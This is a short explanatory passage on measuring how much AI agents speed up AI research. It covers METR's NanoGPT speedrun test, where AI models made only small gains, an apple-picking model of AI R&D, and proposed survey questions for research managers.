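METR has measured AI's contribution more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made 82 improvements that sped up the training 33-fold, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples, and note that many observers think the agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. The contest uses a small model, so its results can't show whether agents would do better on large ones.

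Companies could fill some of the gaps without giving away their methods. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research spending goes on running AI, a figure Cunningham and colleagues need for their calculation. As a cheap first step towards resolving the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.
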